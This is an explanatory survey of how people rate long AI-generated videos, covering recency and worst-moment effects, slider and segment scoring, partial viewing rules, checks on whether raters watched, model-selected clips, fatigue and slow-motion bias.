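Gated DeltaNet led TTT-MLP by 28 Elo points on 18-second clips and trailed it by 42 on 63-second clips. On the usual 400-point Elo scale, raters would prefer TTT-MLP in about 46 of 100 comparisons at 18 seconds and 56 of 100 at 63 seconds. Of the four methods tested at both lengths, the two best at 18 seconds were the two worst at 63. The scores have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of these modest gaps is noise.

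It is risky to use short clips to decide which models to test on longer ones. Dalal and colleagues did this to save money, dropping local attention because it came last and TTT-Linear because it did worse than TTT-MLP. But on the short clips TTT-Linear was only 3 points behind TTT-MLP and 8 ahead of sliding-window attention, which finished second at 63 seconds. TTT-Linear wasn't tested at that length, so its ranking there is unknown.

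Between the test with shorter videos and the one with longer videos, TTT-MLP gained 92 points on Gated DeltaNet for motion naturalness, 86 for aesthetics and 57 for following the text, but only 45 for temporal consistency. Long-range faults should show up most directly in temporal consistency, so these scores don't fit neatly with the idea that the longer videos exposed long-range faults that the shorter ones had hidden. Perhaps the other models' pictures and movement also got worse in longer videos. Or perhaps raters who noticed a long-range fault, such as a kitchen that had changed, marked the video down on whatever axis they were judging.

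### Did the raters change, or the videos?

The reversal also doesn't show that people judge long videos differently, because the models generated a new set of videos for each length. A 63-second cartoon is harder to make because the model has to carry forward more than three times as much information, and Dalal and colleagues think the fixed-size matrix in Gated DeltaNet handles that less well. If they are right, TTT-MLP could have won at 63 seconds simply because its videos were better.

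The pools of methods differed too. Both sets of scores average about 1000, so Gated DeltaNet's fall from 1032 to 991 partly reflects the removal of weak opponents. The gap between two models is safer to compare, though it can still depend on which other models were included, because real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Clip length can appear to affect results when the sets of short and long clips contain different videos. In *MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on detecting deepfakes, one model's accuracy on a four-class task rose from 37.4% with three-second clips to 45.5% with six-second clips. But the six-second set had no videos from one generator, whose videos the models almost never classified correctly. Once the researchers removed that generator from the three-second set too, the average change across the tested models was only 0.1 points.

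User studies of generated video can compare different sets of methods at different clip lengths. *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* used 25 sets of videos at 30 seconds and 15 at 60 seconds, but left some competing methods out of the longer test because they would have needed retraining.

In *MovieRoll*, Ge, Kong and colleagues (2026) came closer to a study that could compare clip lengths. They asked 59 professionals to compare videos from their own model, MovieRoll-Distilled, with videos from ten other models, and collected 750 judgements at 10 seconds, 738 at 30 and 752 at 60. Each video showed a single continuing event. In a smaller test against five of the ten models, they used a new prompt every ten seconds and collected 188 judgements at 30 seconds and another 188 at 60.

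Ge and colleagues report how many judgements they collected at each clip length but pool the results across lengths. MovieRoll-Distilled won between 67.0% and 90.3% of the single-event judgements, depending on the opponent, but these figures don't show whether its advantage grew or shrank with length. A breakdown by length would have been imprecise, because each opponent had only about 75 judgements at each length, drawn from ten prompts. With that many judgements, a 70% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points even if the judgements are independent.

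Their automatic scores do rank the models differently as clips get longer. These scores combine nine measures, including how natural the video looks and how much it changes between its beginning and end. At 10 seconds, Helios-Distilled scored 7.04 and LongLive scored 6.76. At 60 seconds, Helios-Distilled scored 4.13 and LongLive scored 6.09. MovieRoll-Base, the slower model from which the researchers made MovieRoll-Distilled, came second at 10 and 30 seconds, but they left it out at 60 because its videos were too unstable.

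Software produced those scores without human raters, so a reversal like the one in the cartoon study can happen without any change in how people watch. However, the software checks naturalness less closely in longer videos. It uses 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, which is one every 0.6 seconds in a ten-second video and one every 3.75 seconds in a one-minute video, so brief faults are more likely to fall between frames in the longer video.

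Human raters don't always see the whole video. In its test of four-minute videos, *Echo-Infinity* required raters to watch at least 60 seconds of each. *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* (2026) showed raters three five-second excerpts from videos lasting a minute or more. The length in a study's headline is that of the generated video, which may be several times longer than what raters watched.

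To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show the same footage at different lengths. One group could watch the first 18 seconds of each 63-second cartoon while another watched all of it. If the winner changed, the reason couldn't be that the models perform differently on short and long tasks, though the last 45 seconds might contain worse faults. To test attention alone, researchers could show a ten-second passage with a known fault by itself to some raters and as part of a one-minute video to others, then compare how often each group reports the fault.

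## How does a rater turn minutes of video into one score?

If a one-minute video looks good for fifty seconds and terrible for ten, a rater who gives it a single score has to combine the two. Unless the rubric explains how, the score depends on which moments the rater remembers and how much weight they give each one. The experiments on this used real footage with compression damage or streaming problems, so they show how people remember changes in picture quality, but not whether people remember details such as the colour of a character's coat.

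### The ending and the worst moment

In *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues, 1995), viewers rated 30-second sequences. Their ratings were typically about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the same damage came in the last 10 seconds instead of the first 10. This extra influence of recent events is called the recency effect.

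Mercer Moss and colleagues summarise the result as 10% more weight for the last 10 seconds than for the first 10, but the half-point difference implies a larger gap. If viewers take a weighted average of the three ten-second parts, with a third of the weight on the middle one, and damage lowers the rating of the affected part by 4 points, the maximum, then the last part has to count for about 40% of the score and the first for 27%. Milder damage would require a larger gap between the weights.

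The worst moment also has a large influence. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) found the same recency effect in 30-second sequences, but the best predictor of the final rating was how bad the damage was at its peak, and how long it lasted mattered little. *Continuous quality assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Hands and colleagues, 1998) found much the same with 24-minute sequences. If this carries over to generated video, a face that melts for three seconds could lower a model's score nearly as much as one that melts for ten.

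Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, put both effects into one model. Their viewers rated a three-minute video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. In the best fit, a moment's weight decayed exponentially with its distance from the end, with a time constant of 26 seconds, so a moment 60 seconds before the end counted 10% as much as the last moment. Strong damage also counted disproportionately, because the model raised damage to the third power before averaging.

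Later work on streaming found a weaker recency effect. Tran, Pham Ngoc and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming*, showed 71 people videos of one to six minutes whose quality rose and fell with a simulated mobile connection. The formula that best predicted their scores was

$$0.426\,Q_{\text{average}} + 0.280\,Q_{\text{last}} + 0.280\,Q_{\text{worst}} + 0.014\,Q_{\text{best}}.$$

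The last three terms each describe a 50-second stretch, so "last" covers most of a one-minute video. Neither the opening nor shorter endings of 10 to 40 seconds had a significant effect by the study's strict threshold.

Problems early in a video can still affect its final score. In *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2017), 56 people watched videos of a minute or more on a phone, rating them continuously during viewing and again afterward. Final scores generally followed the most recent ratings more closely than earlier ones. This link was much weaker for videos that had frozen twice to reload, apparently because the freezes still lowered viewers' final scores. Even so, a plain average of each video's continuous ratings correlated well with its final score.

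People also differ in what they remember. *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (Duanmu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested 97 viewers with videos of about 30 seconds and found that about 60% of them were influenced most by a poor ending. The others were influenced more by a poor opening or about equally by both. Two raters can therefore notice the same fault and still score the video differently.

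Boredom might partly explain why raters give weight to the opening of a video. In a pilot study, Duanmu and colleagues found that participants gradually lost interest and paid attention only to the first few segments. In the main experiment, viewers had to press a key whenever the video stalled, which gave them a reason to keep watching and let the researchers identify those who didn't.

### Moving a slider during the video

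Continuous rating records opinions as they form, so researchers don't have to rely on what a rater remembers at the end. It works like this:

1. The rater watches with a slider that runs from bad to excellent, and moves it whenever their opinion of the current quality changes.
2. A computer records the slider's position at regular intervals. In the standard method described by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, this happens every half second, so a 60-second video produces 120 readings.
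3. Researchers adjust for raters who use the scale differently, for example by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. They correct for reaction delay. If a rater usually reacts after two seconds, the reading at 42 seconds belongs to the picture at 40.
5. They average the raters' readings at each moment, which gives a curve of quality over time.

The delay is hard to correct for because, as Duanmu and colleagues note, it varies from person to person and even with the stiffness of the slider. It also depends on whether the video has improved or worsened. In a study by Bampis and colleagues, viewers lowered their ratings sharply when a video froze and raised them more slowly afterwards. If researchers shift the whole curve by the same amount, they may place the start of a fault correctly but its end too late.

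Bampis and colleagues compared raters' curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one curve to match another as closely as possible. If a rater's curve for a particular video didn't match anyone else's, they dropped that curve. They still averaged the remaining curves without aligning them, because the technique aligns only two curves at a time.

Pinson and Wolf (2003), in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, tested how long earlier footage affects the ratings viewers give with a slider. They showed 20 people clips from six earlier experiments, using a different order for each half of the group so that they could compare ratings of the same clip after different footage. The effect of the preceding footage disappeared after about 14 seconds, and they concluded that viewers based their ratings on at most the last 9 to 15 seconds.

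That limit applies to the slider's position at a given moment, and the instructions encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes. A rater who has returned the slider to "good" may still remember a terrible opening when asked for a final verdict. But the slider's last position would be a poor overall score for a one-minute video, since even 15 seconds is only a quarter of it.

Moving a slider while watching might also change how people judge the whole video, but it doesn't reliably remove the recency effect from their final scores. In Hands and Avons' experiments, the effect disappeared when viewers rated continuously. Bampis and colleagues' viewers also used a slider throughout, yet recent moments still influenced their final scores more than earlier ones, perhaps because their videos were longer and included freezes. In Duanmu and colleagues' pilot study, people who had used a slider often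 struggled to give an overall score afterwards.

Aldridge and colleagues (1998) found continuous rating reliable over 24 minutes, with no sign of drift or fatigue. But in *Evaluating experiment design with unrepeated scenes for video quality subjective assessment* (2019), Janowski, Malfait and Pinson describe widely differing scoring behaviour as a common problem with the method.

For generated video, a slider suits gradual changes, such as colours that slowly become too strong. It is less suited to errors like a coat that changes colour while the character wearing it is off screen. The rater may lower the slider when the character returns, then raise it again because the picture looks fine, even though the coat is still the wrong colour.

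### Scoring segments and combining the scores

Raters can also score a video in segments. *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026), a study of generated video with 93 participants, included a form with separate rows for 0–15, 15–30 and 30–45 seconds. Participants could mark each segment as consistent, slightly decayed or significantly decayed. If raters fill in such a form after the video ends, they still have to remember when it got worse. Pausing the video to rate each segment avoids this but interrupts the story.

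The first segment may get a generous score because raters have little to compare it with. Pinson and Wolf saw a similar effect when several viewers gave a VHS recording a perfect score near the start of a session, before they had seen any studio-quality video outside training. Viewers who saw the same recording later were less impressed.

Researchers then need a rule for combining the scores. Take a 60-second video that scores 5 for 50 seconds and 1 for the last 10, and compare it with one whose bad stretch comes in the first 10 seconds. The plain average is the same for both:

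$$\frac{50\times5+10\times1}{60}\approx4.33.$$

With Hamberg and de Ridder's 26-second time constant, the last 10 seconds get 35% of the total weight and the first 10 get 5%. The scores become $5-4\times0.35\approx3.6$ and $5-4\times0.05\approx4.8$. To give strong damage extra weight too, one can cube each moment's loss before averaging and take the cube root afterwards:

$$Q=5-\left(\sum_t w_t\,(5-q_t)^3\right)^{1/3},$$

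where $q_t$ is the score at moment $t$ and $w_t$ is that moment's share of the weight.

| Rule | Bad stretch at the end | Bad stretch at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Tran and colleagues' weights, with each stretch scored by its plain average | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Average weighted towards the end | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Weighted towards the end and towards strong damage | 2.2 | 3.5 |
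| Minimum | 1 | 1 |

A rival video that scores 4 from beginning to end gets a 4 under every rule. It ranks below the video with ten terrible seconds under the plain average, wherever those seconds fall, and above it under the minimum. Under the average weighted towards the end, the rival ranks higher if the terrible seconds come last and lower if they come first. The choice of rule can therefore change which of two models ranks higher, even when the raters agree about every second of both videos.

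The minimum is also unreliable, because one slip of the hand among 120 slider readings can decide the score. A common compromise is to average only the worst few percent of readings. The worst 5% of 120 readings, for example, covers three seconds. *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment* (2020) describes this and other options, including a rule under which the score drops sharply when quality falls and recovers slowly when it improves. Bampis and colleagues tried several such rules on quality scores produced by software. The rules generally predicted viewers' final scores better than a plain average did for videos that never froze, but brought no significant improvement across the full set of videos.

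Automatic measures of decline in generated video also have to reduce a whole video to one number. *Reward Forcing* (2025) divides a one-minute video into 30 two-second clips and measures drift as the standard deviation of their image-quality scores. The standard deviation ignores order, so a video that improves can score the same as one that deteriorates. *LongTake* (2026) instead compares the first and last five seconds, which can miss damage in the middle and can't distinguish a video that stays good from one that stays bad.

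### When every segment looks good

No rule for combining segment scores can reveal a fault that raters couldn't see within a single segment. If a green coat goes off screen for a long time and comes back blue, each ten-second segment of a one-minute video is still consistent, so raters might give all six a 5. The average, weighted average and minimum would then all be 5, the same as if the coat had stayed green.

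Comparing every pair of segments is a lot of work, since even a six-segment video has 15 pairs, so it is usually easier to ask raters about the whole video. *A²RD* (2026) describes a method that builds long videos from eight-second segments. Raters watched each complete video and separately scored the consistency of characters, objects and environments. They also scored how smooth the cuts were and whether the story made sense.

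Comparing later moments with the opening takes less work, but it detects changes only in the properties being compared. *LongForcing* (2026) uses software to check one frame per second against the average of the first five. Its measures include excessive colour saturation, which would reveal a picture that slowly becomes garish but could miss a coat changing from green to blue, because the two colours can be equally saturated.

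### Should the end count for more?

There is a good case for giving the end of a video extra weight when a model builds it block by block. Errors accumulate, so the last seconds show most clearly whether the model can keep going, and anyone extending the video has to continue from there. To test *Clean Forcing*, a method for reducing the decline these errors cause, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) generated 50-second videos and showed 33 raters only the last 10 seconds of each. Raters preferred the model with Clean Forcing to the unmodified one in 93.0% of judgements.

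That figure measures how much better the endings were. Wang and colleagues' software scores for the unmodified model decline within the first 15 seconds, so the openings were probably closer in quality. In one example, a glass disappears from the unmodified model's pouring scene within 20 seconds. Someone who starts watching at 40 seconds wouldn't know there had been a glass, unless the prompt mentioned it.

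The opposite view is that ten bad seconds are equally bad wherever they fall. Someone who wants a finished one-minute advert has to fix or discard the video regardless, and a bad opening may drive viewers away before they reach the good part. The case for giving the end more weight is also weaker when a video consists of separate shots, because a failure in the fourth shot may be over by the fifth.

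Different weightings are reasonable for different uses, so the choice shouldn't depend on raters' memories. If about 60% of raters are swayed most by endings and the rest are not, the result depends partly on who took part. Researchers can choose the weights in advance. *Orbia* (2026) does this for its software scores, giving 30% of the weight to the average level over five-second windows and 70% to how well the video keeps up its opening quality. But a heavy weight on decline can give too high a score to a video that is poor throughout, because it has little quality to lose.

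Human raters, too, can use a rubric to reduce a long video to one score. In *TempoMaster* (2025), a video with significant drift or decay scores 1 out of 5 for consistency, however good the rest of it looks. Aesthetic quality is scored separately, so a beautiful video and an ugly one can both get a 1 for consistency but still differ in their aesthetic scores.

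## How much of a long video must a rater watch?

The simplest rule is to make raters watch every video from beginning to end, but this gets expensive. For 50 prompts and two methods, videos of 240 seconds take each rater

$$50 \times 2 \times 240\ \text{s} = 24{,}000\ \text{s} = 400\ \text{minutes},$$

before any time for answering questions or watching anything twice. With the ITU's minimum of 15 raters, that comes to 100 hours. Researchers can cut the bill by using fewer prompts or by giving each rater only some of the videos, which leaves them with fewer judgements. Or they can let raters skip parts of each video, which keeps the number of judgements but changes what raters base them on.

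### Watching one minute out of four

In the user study for *Echo-Infinity*, 30 video-generation researchers judged videos of 30 and 240 seconds, with 50 prompts at each length. For each prompt, they saw one video from each of five methods and picked the best. They had to watch the 30-second videos in full. For the 240-second videos, they had to watch the first 10 seconds, the last 10 seconds and at least 40 more seconds from anywhere in between, using the progress bar to move around.

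With five methods instead of two, watching the longer videos in full would have taken each rater 1,000 minutes. The rule cut the minimum viewing time for these videos to 250 minutes, in addition to 125 minutes for the 30-second videos.

The Echo-Infinity model won 59.5% of 1,500 votes on 30-second videos and 71.7% of 1,500 votes on 240-second videos. At the longer length, its rival Memorize-and-Generate fell from second place, with 14.7%, to last, with 2.1%, while ∞-RoPE rose from last to second. Software scores for picture quality also ranked ∞-RoPE second and Memorize-and-Generate last at 240 seconds, so raters who watched only part of each video probably still put those two in the right order. Memorize-and-Generate's long videos deteriorate so severely that anyone who watches the last ten seconds should notice.

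The growth in Echo-Infinity's lead is harder to explain, because the longer videos used prompts from a different collection and a different viewing rule. Under that rule, the last 10 seconds make up a sixth of what a rater has to watch but only a twenty-fourth of the video. A method with strong endings therefore gets more credit than it would if raters gave every second equal attention.

### What can raters miss?

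Raters who follow this rule see the opening and the ending, so they have a good chance of noticing a lasting change, such as an astronaut who starts with a face mask and finishes without one. They are more likely to miss a fault that appears and disappears within the 220 seconds in between.

Suppose a rater watches one continuous 40-second window, placed at random in that middle part. The window can start at any point in the first 180 seconds of the middle. It will overlap a fault if it starts less than 40 seconds before the fault begins, or at any time before the fault ends. For a fault lasting $d$ seconds, at least 40 seconds from either end of the middle part, the probability is

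$$\frac{40+d}{220-40},$$

which is 42/180, or 23%, for a 2-second fault and 60/180, or 33%, for a 20-second one.

The rater could instead spend the same 40 seconds on eight evenly spaced windows of 5 seconds. One window then starts every 27.5 seconds. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point in that cycle, the probability of an overlap is

$$\frac{5+d}{220/8},$$

which is 7/27.5, or 25%, for the 2-second fault and 25/27.5, or 91%, for the 20-second one.

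| What the rater needs to see | One 40-second window | Eight 5-second windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a 2-second fault | 23% | 25% |
| All of a 2-second fault | 21% | 11% |
| Any part of a 20-second fault | 33% | 91% |
| All of a 20-second fault | 11% | 0% |
| Some of each of two 20-second appearances, 70 seconds apart | 0% | 82% |

The last row represents a long-range fault. A character appears in a green coat for 20 seconds, leaves for 70 and comes back in a blue one for another 20. No single 40-second window can show both coats, but eight short windows usually will. Short windows are worse when the rater has to follow a whole movement, such as a hand passing through a cup and coming out the other side. A window that overlaps a fault only gives the rater a chance to notice it, since the fault may last a fraction of a second.

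Real raters choose where to look, so these percentages don't estimate what the raters in *Echo-Infinity* missed. Those raters knew how video models fail and may have found faults more often than they would have by watching random windows. They could also watch more than the minimum. But the easiest way to obey the rule is to let the video run from 10 seconds to 50 and then jump to the last ten seconds. A rater who always did that would miss the three minutes from 0:50 to 3:50 in every video.

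Letting raters choose which part to watch can also make the comparison uneven. If a rater watches one method's video from 0:30 to 1:10 and another's from 2:30 to 3:10, the second method has had two more minutes to go wrong. Researchers can prevent this by showing the same time windows for every method.

Partial viewing can also make raters disagree when they would have agreed about the same footage, because one may see a fault that the other misses. If two raters each have an independent 33% chance of seeing a fault, exactly one of them sees it 44% of the time. In a group of 30 such raters, about ten would see the fault, and the other twenty would vote as though it weren't there.

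### How long does a judgement take?

Cutting viewing time by three quarters cuts a study's cost by less than that, because raters also need time to think and answer. For *NarrLV*, a benchmark of storytelling by video models, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had graduate researchers in computer vision watch each generated video in full. For each of 600 pairs, three annotators answered three questions: whether the right people and things appeared, whether the events in the prompt happened, and whether one event led properly to the next. Feng and colleagues put the time at about 3 to 6 minutes per video.

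Most models in the benchmark made clips of only 5 to 12 seconds, so watching two of them once, one after the other, would take at most 24 seconds of the 3 to 6 minutes. The annotators also had to read a prompt with up to six story stages and check off each stage, and they may have replayed the clips. The times show that careful judgement is slow even for short videos, but they are little help in estimating how long people need to judge a four-minute one.

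Suppose a rater takes three minutes to answer the questions about each pair of videos, whatever their length. Rating a pair of 240-second videos would then take 11 minutes if the rater watched both in full, but 5 minutes, or 55% less, if the rater watched only 60 seconds of each.

The three annotators often disagreed even after watching the full videos. All three gave the same answer about whether the events happened for 226 of the 600 pairs, and about whether the right things appeared for only 158. On each question, between 69 and 81 pairs received three different answers. Since everyone had watched the same footage, the disagreements must have come from what they noticed or how they judged it.

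The workload in *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* is hard to work out. Its 93 participants compared the researchers' method with five others, using 50 prompts and generated videos of up to 45 seconds. The main text gives "150 comparisons per model pair", which could be a total shared by all the participants. According to the appendix, each participant completed 150 comparisons per model pair. A "comparison" might still mean either a pair of videos or one answer about a pair, because 50 prompts with three criteria also make 150.

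The table shows the viewing time under each reading, if every video lasts 45 seconds and participants watch it once.

| Meaning of "150 comparisons" | Pairs per participant | One video after the other | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 pairs per rival method, shared among all participants | About 8 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 150 answers per rival from each participant, three for each pair | 250 | 6 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours 8 minutes |
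| 150 pairs per rival from each participant | 750 | 18 hours 45 minutes | 9 hours 23 minutes |

The appendix's wording suggests one of the two longer estimates, and the middle one fits the 50 prompts. But the highest estimate is 93 times the lowest, so this study doesn't prove that people can rate long videos for hours, or that a few minutes each is enough. The researchers also don't say how much of each video participants had to watch. Their kappa of 0.78 is high, but it doesn't show how much people watched, because people who all stopped after ten seconds could agree just as well.

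### Did they really watch?

The *Echo-Infinity* raters received a written instruction to watch a minute of video before voting. The voting records used in the analysis contain only their choices, so the records can't show whether the raters followed the instruction.

A playback gate is stricter. It locks the voting button until the video has played for a set time, as in Artificial Analysis' eight-second rule. This ensures that the video played, but the rater may not have been watching. A gate for a rule like *Echo-Infinity*'s would also have to track which seconds had played. If it counted only playing time, a rater could unlock the vote by playing the same ten seconds six times.

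A viewing log records every play, pause and jump, along with the position in the video. Researchers can use it to work out which seconds appeared on screen, discard votes that broke the viewing rule, and compare raters who saw a particular passage with raters who skipped it. That comparison can mislead if raters choose what to watch. Someone who has spotted a strange hand may go looking for more, so the raters who saw a bad passage may already have been more critical. Assigning passages at random avoids this problem.

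Gates and logs can't prove that a rater was paying attention, so researchers add questions with known answers. A correct answer shows attention only around the moment the question covers. To check that raters watched the middle of a four-minute video, researchers could ask what fell off the table at 2:10, and ask about a different moment each time. It is better to ask after the video, because a rater who is watching for falling objects may overlook a coat that changes colour.

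Asking raters for a written reason can also help show how much they watched. "The second astronaut disappears when they reach the stairs" is good evidence that the rater watched that part of the video, whereas "the motion is smoother" could come from someone who watched only five seconds.

### Letting a model choose the moments

If raters can't watch everything, an AI model could watch the whole video first and pick out the parts worth seeing. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge written answers to questions about roughly 100-hour collections of YouTube videos, and it used this method for the people who checked the benchmark's own verdicts. They compared text answers about existing videos, so the study doesn't show how well anyone finds faults in generated footage.

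The procedure for the human check went like this:

1. Each question drew on two video segments of 10 to 30 minutes. A model called Qwen-3.7-Plus received both in full, as two frames per second plus a transcript, along with the question and a reference answer.
2. The model listed the times that showed what the question was about, and the times that supported each sentence of the reference answer.
3. Islam and Song turned those times into 30-second clips.
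4. Workers saw the clips beside two competing answers, with the differences between the answers underlined. They picked the better answer and explained why in at least 20 words.

Three workers judged each of 152 pairs. They chose the benchmark's higher-rated answer in 93.0% of the 456 ratings, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.781. One item in ten was a trivial attention check, and Islam and Song discarded the ratings of anyone who failed one.

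Playing both segments in full would have taken 20 to 60 minutes per rating, or 152 to 456 hours in total. The workers spent only 87 hours, including the time to read the answers and write their explanations.

However, the workers could judge only the clips that Qwen-3.7-Plus had selected. The model searched for evidence supporting the reference answer, so if that answer was wrong, it might have missed the moment that showed the error. It had also helped vet the benchmark by checking that the video supported each reference answer and that the wrong answers ranked in the intended order. A mistake in that vetting could carry over into the clips that people used to check the model's work, so the 93.0% figure is less independent than it looks.

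Islam and Song's tests of AI judges show how a search can fail. They examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61 of them, the search system had never found the deciding evidence. In another 15 or so, it had found the right 30-second stretch, but the frames it passed on missed the deciding moment. One question depended on a label reading "spiny dogfish", which appeared in none of the 128 frames the judges received. The sample included only pairs the judges got wrong, and the searches covered about 100 hours of video, so 61% isn't the rate at which a model would miss things in a four-minute clip.

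Another of their results bears more directly on long-range faults. The best search system ranked at least one of the two necessary segments in its top ten for 79.0% of questions, but ranked both there for only 37.9%. A rater who sees the blue coat but not the green one can't notice the inconsistency.

Finding faults in generated video would be harder in one respect, because the model would have no reference answer indicating what to look for. The fault must also appear in the frames the model receives. At two frames per second, a hand deformation that lasts an eighth of a second has a 25% chance of doing so.

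Raters can't find faults in footage that the model leaves out of its clips. Suppose the clips include 80% of the faults and a rater notices 70% of those. The rater then finds 56% of all the faults. Adding more raters could raise that figure to at most 80%, and agreement among them would not reveal that the other 20% were missing from the clips.

A partial remedy is to mix in some footage that the model didn't choose. Say it selects 60 seconds of a four-minute video, and raters also watch a random 20 seconds of the remaining 180. They have then seen a ninth of the rejected footage, so each brief fault they find there suggests about nine in all the rejected footage. The estimate is rough for a single video, but over a hundred videos it would show whether the model was missing a lot. Raters shouldn't know which clips the model chose, because they might look harder at those.

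### Fatigue

The ITU's guidelines for television tests limit a session to about half an hour. Each of *Echo-Infinity*'s comparisons has five 240-second videos, which take 20 minutes to watch in full, so only one comparison would fit into a session and the 50 prompts would need 50 sessions. If raters watched only 60 seconds of each video, six comparisons would fit and nine sessions would be enough, not counting the time to decide. *Echo-Infinity* gives the raters' workload as the reason for its viewing rule but doesn't say how they divided the 250 minutes of viewing. Feng and colleagues say only that their annotators had "a reasonable daily workload".

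There is little evidence on how quickly people tire of rating long generated video. In studies of real footage, Aldridge and colleagues found no sign of fatigue over 24 minutes of continuous rating, but viewers in Duanmu and colleagues' pilot study lost interest after the first few segments of a video. The two experiments used different videos and tasks, and neither lasted for hours.

Fatigue needn't favour any method to distort the result. Suppose a method would win 72% of careful votes against four rivals. If raters got tired and made a quarter of their choices at random, its share would fall to

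$$0.75 \times 72\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 59\%.$$

That is about the size of the gap between Echo-Infinity's results at its two lengths. If a study tested all the short videos first and all the long ones afterwards, tiredness could hide a real improvement or exaggerate a decline. Mixing the lengths within each session and giving each rater the prompts in a different order spread the votes from tired raters more evenly.

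Researchers can also look for fatigue in the viewing logs. If raters watch 90 seconds of each video in their first session and exactly the required 60 in their last, they have probably started doing the minimum. Repeating a few early comparisons near the end tests for fatigue more directly, although raters may remember their first answers. If their choices change much more often than they do when a comparison is repeated after a short break, the sessions are probably too long.

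## Should raters be able to slow down, replay and step through frames?

Most people watch a video once, at normal speed. A rating protocol can let raters change the playback speed, replay the video or step through it one frame at a time. These controls help raters find faults, but they can also make good motion look wrong and lead raters to give small errors more weight than an ordinary viewer would.

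Most of the measurements come from football refereeing and tests of compressed real footage. Several research teams have let raters replay or step through generated clips, but the clips were short, and the teams didn't compare these raters with others who lacked the controls.

### How playback speed changes motion

Suppose an object's position at time $t$ is $x(t)$. If the video plays at $s$ times its normal speed, a viewer who has watched for $t$ seconds sees the object at $x(st)$. Its apparent velocity and acceleration are

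$$\frac{d}{dt}x(st)=s\,v(st), \qquad \frac{d^2}{dt^2}x(st)=s^2\,a(st),$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the real velocity and acceleration. Velocity changes in proportion to the playback speed, but acceleration changes with its square. At half speed, a fall under gravity of 9.8 m/s² looks like a fall at $0.5^2\times9.8=2.45$ m/s², which is between the gravity of the Moon and that of Mars.

The table shows the effects on a one-minute video at 24 frames per second.

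| Playback speed | Time to watch the video | Apparent gravity | A three-frame fault lasts | A 40-second absence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 4 minutes | 0.61 m/s² | 0.5 s | 160 s |
| Half | 2 minutes | 2.45 m/s² | 0.25 s | 80 s |
| Normal | 1 minute | 9.8 m/s² | 0.125 s | 40 s |
| Double | 30 seconds | 39.2 m/s² | 0.06 s | 20 s |

Slow playback should help raters catch brief faults. A sixth finger that appears for three frames is easy to miss at normal speed, but at quarter speed it stays on screen for half a second. Raters also get more time to follow a complicated movement, such as two people's arms crossing. Slow playback could make long-range faults harder to catch, such as a coat changing colour, because raters have to remember the earlier colour for longer.

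Slow playback also makes it hard to judge whether motion is natural. Even in real footage, a dropped cup seems to drift to the floor and a walking person seems to float. Some generated videos have this problem at normal speed, so a rater watching at half speed can't easily tell whether the model or the player caused it.

In principle, raters could correct for playback speed. *Time and video speed perception* (2025) gives an event's original duration as the clip's duration multiplied by the playback speed, so a fall that takes two seconds at half speed originally took one. But according to the study, it is unclear whether people do anything like this calculation when they judge how long an action lasted.

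Slowing a video down doesn't add detail. At quarter speed, a 24-frame-per-second video shows only six new frames a second, so smooth movement looks jerky. Some players fill the gaps with invented frames, which can hide the model's errors or add new ones.

### Does slow motion change people's judgement?

*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage from a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion could see an action as more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were four times higher among juries that saw only the slow version.

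Telling viewers that a video has been slowed down may not prevent the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, the effect persisted even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. The abstract reposted by Bownds (2016) in *Slow motion increases perceived intent* reports that in four more experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

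Few rubrics for generated video ask about intent, but the experiments suggest that people can know a video is in slow motion and still let its speed affect their judgement. A rater might do the same when deciding whether a fall looks natural.

Referees have more practice at judging movement, and the results for them conflict. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, showed 60 tackles to 88 elite referees from five countries. Each referee saw each clip once, half of them at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Their choice of no card, a yellow card or a red card matched an expert panel's decision 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, which wasn't a significant difference.

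But slow motion made the referees harsher, multiplying the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5. The statistical model fitted by Spitz and colleagues implies that a typical referee has a 6% chance of giving a red card for a typical yellow-card tackle at normal speed and a 13% chance in slow motion. The similar accuracy figures don't show this shift because greater harshness corrects some decisions and makes others wrong.

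Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no such bias among 80 elite English officials. On average, the officials called 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, which was not a significant difference. In slow motion, they judged yellow-card incidents as less severe and red-card incidents as more severe, which made the two easier to tell apart.

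The designs differ in a way that could explain some of this, and neither experiment changed only the speed. Spitz and colleagues' slow clips showed the same action for four times as long, so referees had more time to look. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so their slow clips showed only a quarter as much of the action, centred on the moment of contact.

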